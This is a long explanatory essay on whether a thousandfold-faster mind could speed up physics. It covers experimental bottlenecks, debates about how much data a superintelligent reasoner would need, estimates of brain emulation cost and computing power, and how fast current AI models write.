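The waits would be crippling if physicists could take no further step until a theory had passed its test. In fact Karl Schwarzschild solved Einstein's equations for the space around a star within weeks of their publication, and physicists later recognised that his solution describes black holes. Einstein predicted the waves in 1916 and applied the theory to the universe as a whole in 1917. All of this came before the eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the wait held up no real progress, and on this case they are right. (They put it at eight years, which fits only if one counts from a provisional prediction Einstein made in 1911.)

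They also argue that the theory was clearly correct already, because it explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. They think scientists give less credit for explaining old data mainly to guard against hindsight and cheating, and that a more careful reasoner would not need this safeguard.

Einstein's 1911 prediction of how much the sun bends starlight supports their argument, though they do not mention it. The prediction was only half the correct value. Astronomers set out to test it at an eclipse in 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped them. By the time anyone had a usable measurement, Einstein had found the other half himself while finishing general relativity. But he was also confident about several of his unified theories, which never had a success like explaining Mercury's orbit to support them. A physicist who relied on his own judgment for 3,500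 years between tests would need that judgment to be good.

Physicists spent some of the 99 years arguing about theory rather than waiting. In 1936 Einstein briefly convinced himself that gravitational waves did not exist, and theorists argued until the late 1950s about whether they could carry energy. Physicists thinking a thousand times faster might have got through those two decades of argument in about a week. They could also have designed the detectors quickly, but somebody would still have had to make the lasers and mirrors and build vacuum tubes four kilometres long.

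### Thinkism

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made much the same argument as Pinker. Kelly used the title word for the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. He imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He argued that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary experiments haven't been done yet and experiments on living cells take time. Similarly, he argued, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

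Kelly expected AI to speed up science, perhaps a good deal, but he disputed that the results would be instant. He later listed the idea that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions for which he saw no evidence (Kelly, 2017).

Kelly goes too far in saying that the physicists would learn nothing, because old data can contain answers that nobody has found. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit since 1859, but it went unexplained for 56 years until Einstein had the right idea. The scenario that Kelly mocked in his essay began with an AI that took a few hours to solve the problem of how proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, which supports Kelly's point that somebody has to collect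 the data first.

*Think Twice* (2013), What Is Future's long reply to Kelly, argues that experiments need not stay slow. Researchers can shrink them, run many at once, and choose better ones. One machine it describes tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Researchers could also drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Tower of Pisa. A fall of one millimetre takes about 14 thousandths of a second, compared with more than three seconds from the tower.

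The reply also cites the Second World War, when engineers developed radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. Its guess is that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. If so, the non-thinking part of research can speed up under pressure. But the Manhattan Project got its speed by building whole factories, so it is weak evidence for what thought alone can achieve.

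Yudkowsky and Soares add that a fast thinker can combine many tests in one messy experiment and spend the extra thought on untangling the results, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. Some engineers of the first GPS satellites weren't convinced that the onboard clocks would need correcting for relativity, so the team provided for both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, where better equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. But the project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, or about 15% faster than planned, which is far short of a thousandfold.

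Such methods suit chemistry and biology better than much of fundamental physics. Physicists can't choose when an eclipse happens, and LIGO needs long arms because a gravitational wave stretches a shorter arm by less. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a competent civilisation could have tested general relativity sooner by observing the effects of black holes, or in a day by putting clocks on satellites. Physicists in 1915 had neither the telescopes nor the rockets for these tests, so a fast Einstein would have had to wait for people to build them.

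Simulation is another way to avoid the wait, and it works well where scientists already know the laws. It can't reveal a new law of physics, because a simulated world follows only the laws its programmers gave it.

### Other work in the meantime

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the writer Gwern Branwen considers the value of extra thinking time using a room from the cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. A year passes inside the room during one day outside, a 365-fold speed-up, and nobody inside can leave or communicate until the day is over. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. A hedge fund might send its analysts in for a year to get ahead of its rivals, and a software company might clear its backlog of bugs. But a researcher would soon get stuck for lack of a single email or spare part, and would have nobody to tell him that his approach was crazy. Gwern expects that academics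 who shut themselves away for a millennium would almost certainly waste it.

He then argued that sceptics imagine fast AI in this chamber, but that a simulated brain would be much better off. It could stay connected to the outside world, although a web page that loads in one second would keep it waiting six minutes. It would not age, so it would have time for a dozen doctorates. While it waited, it could work on something else, or slow to normal speed if it had nothing to do.

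A fast physicist gets far more done if he can switch projects while an experiment runs. If each project needs thirty days of thought and then a one-day experiment, by Amdahl's law a thousandfold speed-up in thinking shortens the project from 31 days to just over one, a factor of thirty. But the thinking now takes only 43 minutes, so he can start the next project while the experiment runs and get through 33 projects a day. His total output is then about a thousand times that of one human, provided that he has more than thirty laboratories and the projects don't depend on each other.

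Einstein's projects did depend on each other. General relativity grew out of special relativity, so he could not have worked on both at the same time. Amdahl's law applies in full to steps that must come in order.

### How little data would be enough?

Perhaps a sufficiently good reasoner would need far fewer experiments. Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* makes the boldest case for this. In the story, one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, some brightening by a factor of exactly 256 and others dimming by the same factor. The changes form a binary message, which stops after a month and a half and about four million bits.

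A second message of the same kind follows ten years later, and then a third. Physicists work out from the first that the pattern may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The second confirms this and shows the objects moving. The third provides information about acceleration, which forces a major correction to the physicists' equations, and by the fifth there are almost no surprises. The senders turn out to be rather dim beings running Earth as a simulation. Humanity spends half a billion years preparing its escape, which is three days of the senders' time.

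Yudkowsky argues that Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one. In principle, one bit of data can be expected to rule out up to half of what a reasoner still thinks possible, so twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one theory in a million. The basic laws of physics can be stated briefly, and a photograph contains millions of bits.

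The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that most of those bits are useless for the purpose. Two falling apples accelerate downward together and do not visibly move toward each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance inside a closed case to measure such a force. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to suppose that an object 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple was outside the frame, and a constant downward push is a much simpler guess. titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made by programs that contain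 no law of gravitation.

titotal was arguing against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be under consideration. But a theory that is one of countless candidates is not of much use until an observation favours it. A better reasoner does not always save much data either. In the comments on the story at Overcoming Bias, one reader compared a mind that rules out half the remaining hypotheses each day with one that rules out a quarter. Starting from a billion, the better mind needs about 30 days and the other about 72.

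Yudkowsky's theoretical limit also requires infinite computing power, because it comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight. Pinker called this blind search through theories hopeless. The limit may be relevant to the humans in the story, who think roughly sixty billion times faster than the senders, but it has little bearing on a mind only a thousand times faster than Einstein's.

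Several commenters objected that the people in the story have more to work with than the messages. These people have thousands of years of science behind them and live in a world with space, objects and laws of motion, so they can guess that the senders' world is a variation on their own. A machine that had seen only an apple would lack all this. One commenter added that an AI with internet access would have humanity's accumulated knowledge and would not need to start from a few webcam frames. The objection about prior knowledge is good against the apple example but weak against the sped-up Einstein, who remembers everything the real one learned.

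### Relativity in 1862

If discoveries depend largely on prior knowledge, physicists may sometimes already know enough to make one without realizing it. In the comments under Aaronson's post, Mateus Araújo argued that special relativity needed only Newton's mechanics and the classical theory of electromagnetism, which he dated to 1862, so a superintelligence could have found it 43 years early. General relativity also needed differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, but mathematicians had developed that without experiments. So the fast mind might have had both theories in 1862.

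For special relativity this is quite plausible. James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism change form when Newton's rules are used to convert between observers moving relative to each other, and anyone could have noticed that on paper. Hippolyte Fizeau had already measured the speed of light in moving water in 1851, a result that Einstein later counted among his main evidence. But in 1862 Maxwell's theory was new and had rivals, and Heinrich Hertz did not produce the radio waves it implies until the late 1880s. A physicist might have invented relativity in 1862, but would have had trouble justifying new laws of space and time on the basis of a theory that was still unconfirmed.

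Other discoveries seem to have waited mainly for someone to think of them. What Is Future suggests that the Romans could have made hot-air balloons, and notes that the Assyrians had lenses some 2,700 years ago but never built a microscope. Suitable cloth and clear glass may have been harder to get than this implies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more recent example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Biologists knew of the bacterial immune system CRISPR from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

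A thousandfold faster Einstein would probably begin with a burst of discoveries of this sort, because the data already exist and nearly all the remaining work is thinking. It is hard to guess how long the burst would last, because nobody knows how many such discoveries remain. Once he had made them all, p would fall, and so would his advantage.

### Estimates of the bottleneck

Amodei imagined millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and working ten to a hundred times faster than a human. He proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists do for labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Similarly, being smarter helps only until something else becomes the limit, such as data, time for experiments, or permission from other people. Some systems are also too chaotic to predict far ahead, and the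 laws of physics set further limits.

Amodei thought the returns to intelligence would be high in biology. He estimated that about one major new tool or technique a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, and he thought that many more talented researchers could increase the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more. His example of low returns was particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He wasn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Over time, though, he expected intelligence to find ways around many of these limits. Amodei's company sells AI, so his doubts about particle physics may be stronger evidence than his hopes for biology.

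*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Its model accounts for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work in parallel. Total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Once the need for experiments and equipment is included, the requirement rises to 10,000 times as much thinking. Even under the paper's conservative assumptions, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches that of humans, so the paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. It predicts a smaller speedup in high-energy physics, where experiments are slow and expensive.

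That conclusion depends on how easily thinking can replace physical work, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is near zero, more thinking adds little without more physical work, and when σ is large, either can easily replace the other. The version of the model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that separates thinking from physical work sets σ at 1. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of American spending on research and development. Amdahl's law is the same kind of formula with σ at one half. If thinking keeps its weight of 0.7 and increases a thousandfold while physical work stays the same, research effort grows as follows.

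| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| near 0 | none |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 126 times |
| 2 | 503 times |

If σ is one half, even infinite thinking would multiply research effort by only 3.3, and a century of progress in a decade would require far more physical work. Pinker and his critics largely disagree about which row of the table applies.

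Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research, where the experiments are computer runs. In their baseline model, computing power and human thought are strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, σ came out at about zero. These results fall at opposite ends of the table, and they note that data on research computing and wages are scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could take over research tasks from humans as it becomes cheaper and more capable, but it deliberately leaves out limits on the computing power available for training and experiments, so it can't be used to tell which row is right.

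If economists cannot estimate σ precisely for computer experiments, where every run leaves a record, an estimate for physics as a whole would be mostly guesswork. Single cases are easier to work out. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964. In 1994 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the collider that would find it, and in 2012 CERN announced the discovery. If fast thinkers had reduced the first thirty years to nothing, the eighteen years spent building the collider and collecting data would still have limited the speed-up to a factor of 2.7, unless those thinkers had also found a faster way to build colliders.

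## Could a human brain be simulated a thousand times faster than life?

Aaronson argued that a fast Einstein is possible in principle because a computer could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. This kind of simulation, called whole brain emulation, requires a scan of one particular brain, a model of how its cells behave, and a computer to run it. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the scan to the learned numbers in an artificial neural network. Even a perfect scan would be useless without the model of the cells.

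*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the field's first roadmap, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. Imitating Einstein's writings would not be enough for Aaronson's purpose, because the AI has to deal with problems Einstein never met.

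Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that engineers could build a brain emulation without understanding why the brain works, if they had a list of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. This is why Aaronson could do without a definition of intelligence. The emulation would not repeat Einstein's thoughts exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that it behave as the original might have.

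### Einstein's brain

Einstein died in Princeton on 18 April 1955. Thomas Harvey, the hospital's pathologist, removed the brain during the autopsy, hardened it in formaldehyde and cut it into about 240 blocks. He kept most of them for decades and sent samples to researchers who asked. In 1985 the neuroscientist Marian Diamond reported that one of the four areas she examined had more supporting cells per neuron than the same area in eleven other men.

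Aaronson remarked that we might have known the detailed structure of Einstein's brain if Harvey had used cold formaldehyde instead of warm, but temperature was probably not the only problem. Harvey began hours after Einstein died, when synapses, the junctions between neurons, were already deteriorating. Formaldehyde also soaks into a whole brain slowly, and the solvents used to embed the blocks damage the fatty membranes that a scan would need to show. Nobody can now trace the fibres from block to block, especially as some tissue is missing.

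A proof of principle could use any brilliant physicist's brain, but the donor would have to be dead, because mapping synapses requires cutting the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick.

### Scanning a brain

Researchers photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and software traces each nerve fibre from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. The first animal with a complete wiring diagram was a roundworm with 302 neurons. A diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses. A newer map covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons.

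The largest human sample mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. The data filled 1.4 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron, and that the original release included only 104 corrected cells of about 16,000. Imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Recent zebrafish projects spent roughly $100 per neuron on reconstruction, and at that price a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion.

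The price of mapping neurons is falling, however. The roundworm's cost an estimated $16,500 each. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that proofreading a map of a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole project could take 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about $100 million and five years for the whole project. Its estimate relies on expanding the tissue to twenty times its size so that light microscopes can see the synapses, tagging neurons in different colours, and using better tracing software from Google. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price. The essay, whose writer found brain emulation absurd in 2023, expects some readers to live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades.

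### From a wiring diagram to a working brain

A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but it does not fully determine how they behave. A 2021 experiment on mouse cortex found that larger synapses are reliably stronger, so a scan can supply some of the missing information. But electron microscopes reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how a cell responds, and most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that can change the behaviour of whole circuits.

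The simplest common model treats a neuron as a leaky bucket. Incoming signals raise its voltage, which gradually drains away. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The model works surprisingly well for flies. In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues credit whole-brain fly models with predicting the circuits behind feeding and grooming. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company in which one of the survey's authors holds shares, connected leaky-bucket models of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. *The Verge* ran an article disputing that this was a fly uploaded to a computer.

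Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the simulated fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections. An Einstein simulated this way would be no use however fast he ran, because by his Tuesday he would have forgotten what he worked out on Monday, less than a minute and a half earlier by our clocks.

Simulations of larger brains also lack much of what would make them a particular person's brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran 86 billion leaky-bucket neurons with 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They divided the brain into about 20,000 regions averaging four million neurons each and took the connections between regions from MRI scans. Within those limits the individual synapses are random, and the program can regenerate them from a random-number formula instead of storing them.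 The synapses don't change through learning, because Feng and colleagues judged the biological evidence too thin to determine how they should.

A more detailed simulation of the mouse cortex ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer in 2025. It has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. It draws on databases of cell types and connections, so it too represents a typical mouse rather than any individual.

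Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany have shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network of 20 billion neurons, as many as in the human cortex. The mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny, quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, said that people can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain". A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick reaches a similar conclusion. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the review proposes judging such models by how much biological data constrains them rather than by how many neurons they contain.

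### How much computing power?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed by multiplying the number of parts to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. To follow the voltage along every branch of every neuron, they assumed 10^15 short segments, a thousand operations per update of each segment and ten thousand updates a second. This comes to 10^22 operations per second for a simulation running in real time, so simulating Einstein a thousand times faster would take 10^25.

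For comparison, Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" (September 2026) estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. That is enough for half a million current Nvidia chips, at about 1.8 kilowatts per chip including the surrounding equipment. Together, those chips could perform roughly 10^21 low-precision operations per second.

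| What the model tracks | Operations per second, real time | A thousand times faster | Data centres like Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 10^18 | 0.001 |
| Firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 10^21 | 1 |
| Voltage along each neuron's branches | 10^22 | 10^25 | 10,000 |
| Chemistry inside each cell as well | 10^25 | 10^28 | 10 million |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 10^33 | 1 trillion |

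According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, participants in the workshop behind the roadmap considered the second, third and fourth rows most plausible. Later work has not settled which is right. Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. They estimate that the first Colossus, with 100,000 chips, could in theory run a human brain with simplified neurons in real time. Programs that update a synapse only when a signal arrives might cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. Their estimates leave out long-term learning, so the simulated brain could not form new memories either.

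In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match what the human brain can do, given the right software. His estimate covers any program that can do what the brain does, so it is more relevant to AI in general than to copying Einstein.

Real simulations also fall far short of a machine's theoretical peak speed. Feng and colleagues sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of the roughly 2.2 quintillion their processors could theoretically manage. Most of the work is fetching scattered items from memory, with only trivial arithmetic on each one.

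### Why a bigger computer is not enough

A data centre twice as large could run two Einsteins, or one in more detail, but it might not run one any faster. A brain's activity at each moment depends on the moment before, so the computer has to finish one time step before it can complete the next. Simulations commonly use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so at a thousand times the speed of life the computer would have 100 nanoseconds for each step to update the neurons, deliver their signals and add up the results. Light travels about 30 metres in that time, and a signal in a cable about 20. If every part had to exchange signals with every other part at each step, the computer would have to fit within that distance.

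Network equipment sets an even tighter limit. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop across the network, more than ten times as long as the whole step would last.

The brain also has delays, and a signal between distant regions can take many milliseconds. Feng and colleagues use this time to send messages early, on average about 76 steps before the receiving neurons need them. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, or 100 kilometres per second after a thousandfold speed-up. Signals in cables are still two thousand times faster than that. Engineers could therefore spread a brain 15 centimetres long over 300 metres without making its signals late, provided that they kept neighbouring neurons on neighbouring chips. So the speed of light does not rule out a thousandfold Einstein, but it limits how the chips could be arranged.

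Present machines are a long way from this speed. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the record for a standard test network that represents a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. On four chips from the British company Graphcore, the network ran 22.7 times faster than life, so each step took 4.4 microseconds. On eight chips, the speed fell to at most 15.6 times, because communication between the chips took longer. The previous record, from 2023, was 20 times. Researchers who build such models hope to reach 100 times, and Aaronson's Einstein would need ten times that speed, with a network a million times larger.

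| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Speed compared with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer, Japan | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 times slower |
| Human brain, 14,012 graphics chips | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65–119 times slower |
| Patch of cortex, four Graphcore chips | 77,000 | 300 million | 22.7 times faster |
| BrainScaleS-2, one analogue chip | 512 | 131,072 | about 1,000 times faster |

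BrainScaleS-2, a chip developed at Heidelberg University, already runs at Aaronson's speed. Its circuits are small electrical models of neurons. Their voltages follow the same equations as those of real neurons, but change continuously rather than in calculated steps, and about a thousand times faster because the components are so small. Each neuron circuit has only 256 synapses, while a neuron in the cortical patch averages 3,880. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the patch alone would need more than 2,000 of these chips. A human brain with 100 trillion synapses would need some 760 million, and connecting them would again be the difficulty. Other brain-inspired chips have been used for larger networks. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, for instance, describes putting the fly's wiring diagram on Intel's research chips.

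Power would be another obstacle. The Graphcore chips used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a signal reached a synapse. If 100 trillion synapses each handled about three signals a second, as in the patch, an equally efficient simulation of a human brain would draw 4 megawatts in real time, compared with about 20 watts for a real brain. At a thousandfold speed it would draw 4 gigawatts, more than four times the power of Colossus 2, and that is for the leaky-bucket version without learning.

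### Is thinking computation?

All of this assumes that thinking is a kind of computation. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can compute anything that a physical process can. They add that the thesis, even if true, does not guarantee that the computation is feasible. Pinker would probably accept that thinking is computation, since he defended the computational theory of mind in *How the Mind Works* (1997).

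The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding, even if the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man who understands no Chinese but follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and so gives answers that pass for a native speaker's. If Searle's objection is right, the simulated Einstein would understand nothing he said. But he might still write down general relativity in four days, and Aaronson's argument was about what the AI would say.

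The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose goes further and denies that a computer could even reproduce the behaviour. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can nevertheless see that such statements are true, so their insight cannot come from following rules. He thinks it comes from undiscovered physics acting through quantum effects in tiny protein tubes inside neurons. A common reply is that mathematicians can see the truth of Gödel's statement only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about whatever rules describe their own mind. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states would last less than a trillionth of a second, far too short a time to affect how neurons fire.

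In his 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson considered whether a person's choices might depend on quantum states in the brain. If they do, no scan could guarantee an AI that says exactly what Einstein would have said, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly. But a scan might still produce a physicist very much like him, which is all the thought experiment needs.

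## How fast do today's AI systems think?

Brain simulations are far too slow to produce a fast Einstein. Language models don't have to copy a brain, and today's already write much faster than people talk. It is harder to say how much faster they think, partly because people mean different things by speed. Some compare the processor's clock rate with the firing rate of neurons, some measure how fast one model writes (its serial speed), and others add up the work of many copies running in parallel. Serial speed is the closest match to Aaronson's example because he began with a single fast mind.

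### From clock ticks to tokens

An AI chip runs at more than a billion clock cycles a second, while a neuron fires a few hundred times at most. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares assume a neuron fires a hundred times a second. They calculate that even if a machine needed a thousand transistor steps in a row to match each firing, it would think ten thousand times faster than a human. They present this as an estimate of what physics permits, not as a description of current models.

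Current models are far below that speed, because a chip does very little in a single tick. To produce one token, a model passes the text so far through perhaps a hundred layers. Each layer multiplies large tables of numbers and needs the previous layer's results before it can start. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post from 2024, estimates the timing for Nvidia's A100 chip, which ran at up to 1.41 billion ticks a second. A multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 millionths of a second, partly because the numbers have to travel to and from memory. At two multiplications per layer, a hundred layers take 20 thousandths of a second, or about 28 million ticks. The model repeats this for every token, so by this estimate it could write at most 50 tokens a second.

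Engineers have since passed that limit, though clock speeds have risen only slightly. They split each multiplication among many chips, and some build chips that hold the whole model in fast memory beside the arithmetic units. They also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This saves time because a model can process existing tokens in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time.

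### How close is a thousandfold?

An English speaker says about 150 words a minute, so a thousand times that speed is 2,500 words, or roughly 3,300 tokens, a second. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* showed the following speeds in autumn 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The Intelligence Index is the firm's combined score on a set of difficult tests.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
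|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 60 | 89 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 59 | 94 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 57 | 67 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (maximum effort) | 36 | 235 | 71 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | 428 | 128 |
| Mercury 2.5 | no score | 1,178 | 353 |
| Celeris-1 | no score | 1,581 | 474 |

The strongest models would need to be 35 to 50 times faster to reach Aaronson's speed. At 28 times human speed, the eight years between Einstein's equivalence principle and his field equations would take about three and a half months, compared with three days at Aaronson's speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode that makes some of its models up to 2.5 times faster, which would bring Opus 5.5 up to about 70 times the speed of speech.

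Weaker models come closer to a thousand times human speed. According to *Fastest AI in 2026*, a software company's guide, the chip company Cerebras runs Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 2,600 tokens a second, 780 times the speed of speech. But Scout dates from April 2025 and is much weaker than the models at the top of the table. Top speeds are also rising quickly. Early in 2026, the fastest model that Artificial Analysis listed was Mercury 2, at 809 tokens a second, about half the speed of Celeris-1.

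These multiples are rough, because people may think faster than they talk and developers divide text into tokens in different ways. The commercial guide Build Fast with AI reports that after one update to how Claude divides text, the same text took up to 35% more tokens. At the full 35%, Aaronson's Einstein would need about 4,500 tokens a second.

### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people take in information, make choices and act at about ten bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. They drew on the game of Twenty Questions. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have chosen from about a million things, which is 20 bits, within a few seconds.

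A skilled typist also produces about ten bits per second. She types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any of about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of a thousand takes about ten bits. The rate ignores how hard she strikes the keys because, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes, only differences that change the outcome of the task count.

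Finger speed does not seem to set the limit, because people also take in information slowly. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about five and a half seconds, taking in the 65 bits that distinguish one scrambled cube from all the others, or 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in 18 bits a second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits a second. The senses deliver about a billion bits a second, and nobody knows why so little of this affects behaviour. According to Case Western Reserve University, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but added that unconscious tasks such as walking might show much higher rates.

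If each character carries one bit, as in the typist calculation, a token carries a little under four bits, so Opus 5.5 writes at about 350 bits a second, or 35 times the human rate of ten. This is nearly the same comparison as before in different units, and neither version measures how long it takes to have an idea. Einstein needed eight years to work out the field equations, but at ten bits a second he could have typed the four-page paper announcing them in under fifteen minutes.

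### How much thought is in a token?

A model trained to reason may write a lot before it answers. On Artificial Analysis' speed test, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort typically took more than ten minutes to begin its reply. At 94 tokens a second, that is enough time to write about 59,000 tokens, or 44,000 words, which would take a person almost five hours to say aloud. If a human expert could settle the same question with ten minutes' thought, the model would answer no sooner, despite writing 28 times faster than a person speaks.

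Users can ask for less of this thinking. The table gives the figures for the same model at each of its effort settings.

| Effort | Seconds before the answer starts | Cost per task | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | $0.98 | 35 |
| Medium | 23 | $2.45 | 48 |
| High | 47 | $3.46 | 52 |
| Extra high | 146 | $6.05 | 57 |
| Maximum | 627 | $10.04 | 59 |

The model writes at roughly the same rate throughout. Its score improves because it writes more, but with sharply diminishing returns. The last step quadruples the wait and adds two points.

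A token can also accomplish more than one step of human thinking. For example, a model may write the name of a theorem that a person would have to look up. Models also read in parallel, so they can usually take in a 100,000-word book within a minute, while a person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours.

Timing people and machines on the same exam avoids the problem of counting tokens. The Putnam competition gives North American undergraduates six hours to solve twelve very hard mathematics problems. Axiom Math's AI system is a team of agents that writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. Very few students solve eight, so the system kept pace with the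 best of them, but it wasn't a thousand times faster.

It also needed far more words. The first problem, traditionally one of the easiest, took the system 110 minutes and seven million tokens. A student has half an hour per problem on average, and speaking that many words would take at least 24 days without a break. The comparison somewhat favours the students, because they did not have to write in Lean. Axiom Math (2026) lists calculus among the subjects where a problem can be easy for humans but painstaking to formalise, or put into a form that a computer can check. AI systems have also improved a good deal in the year since.

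### Two proofs that already existed

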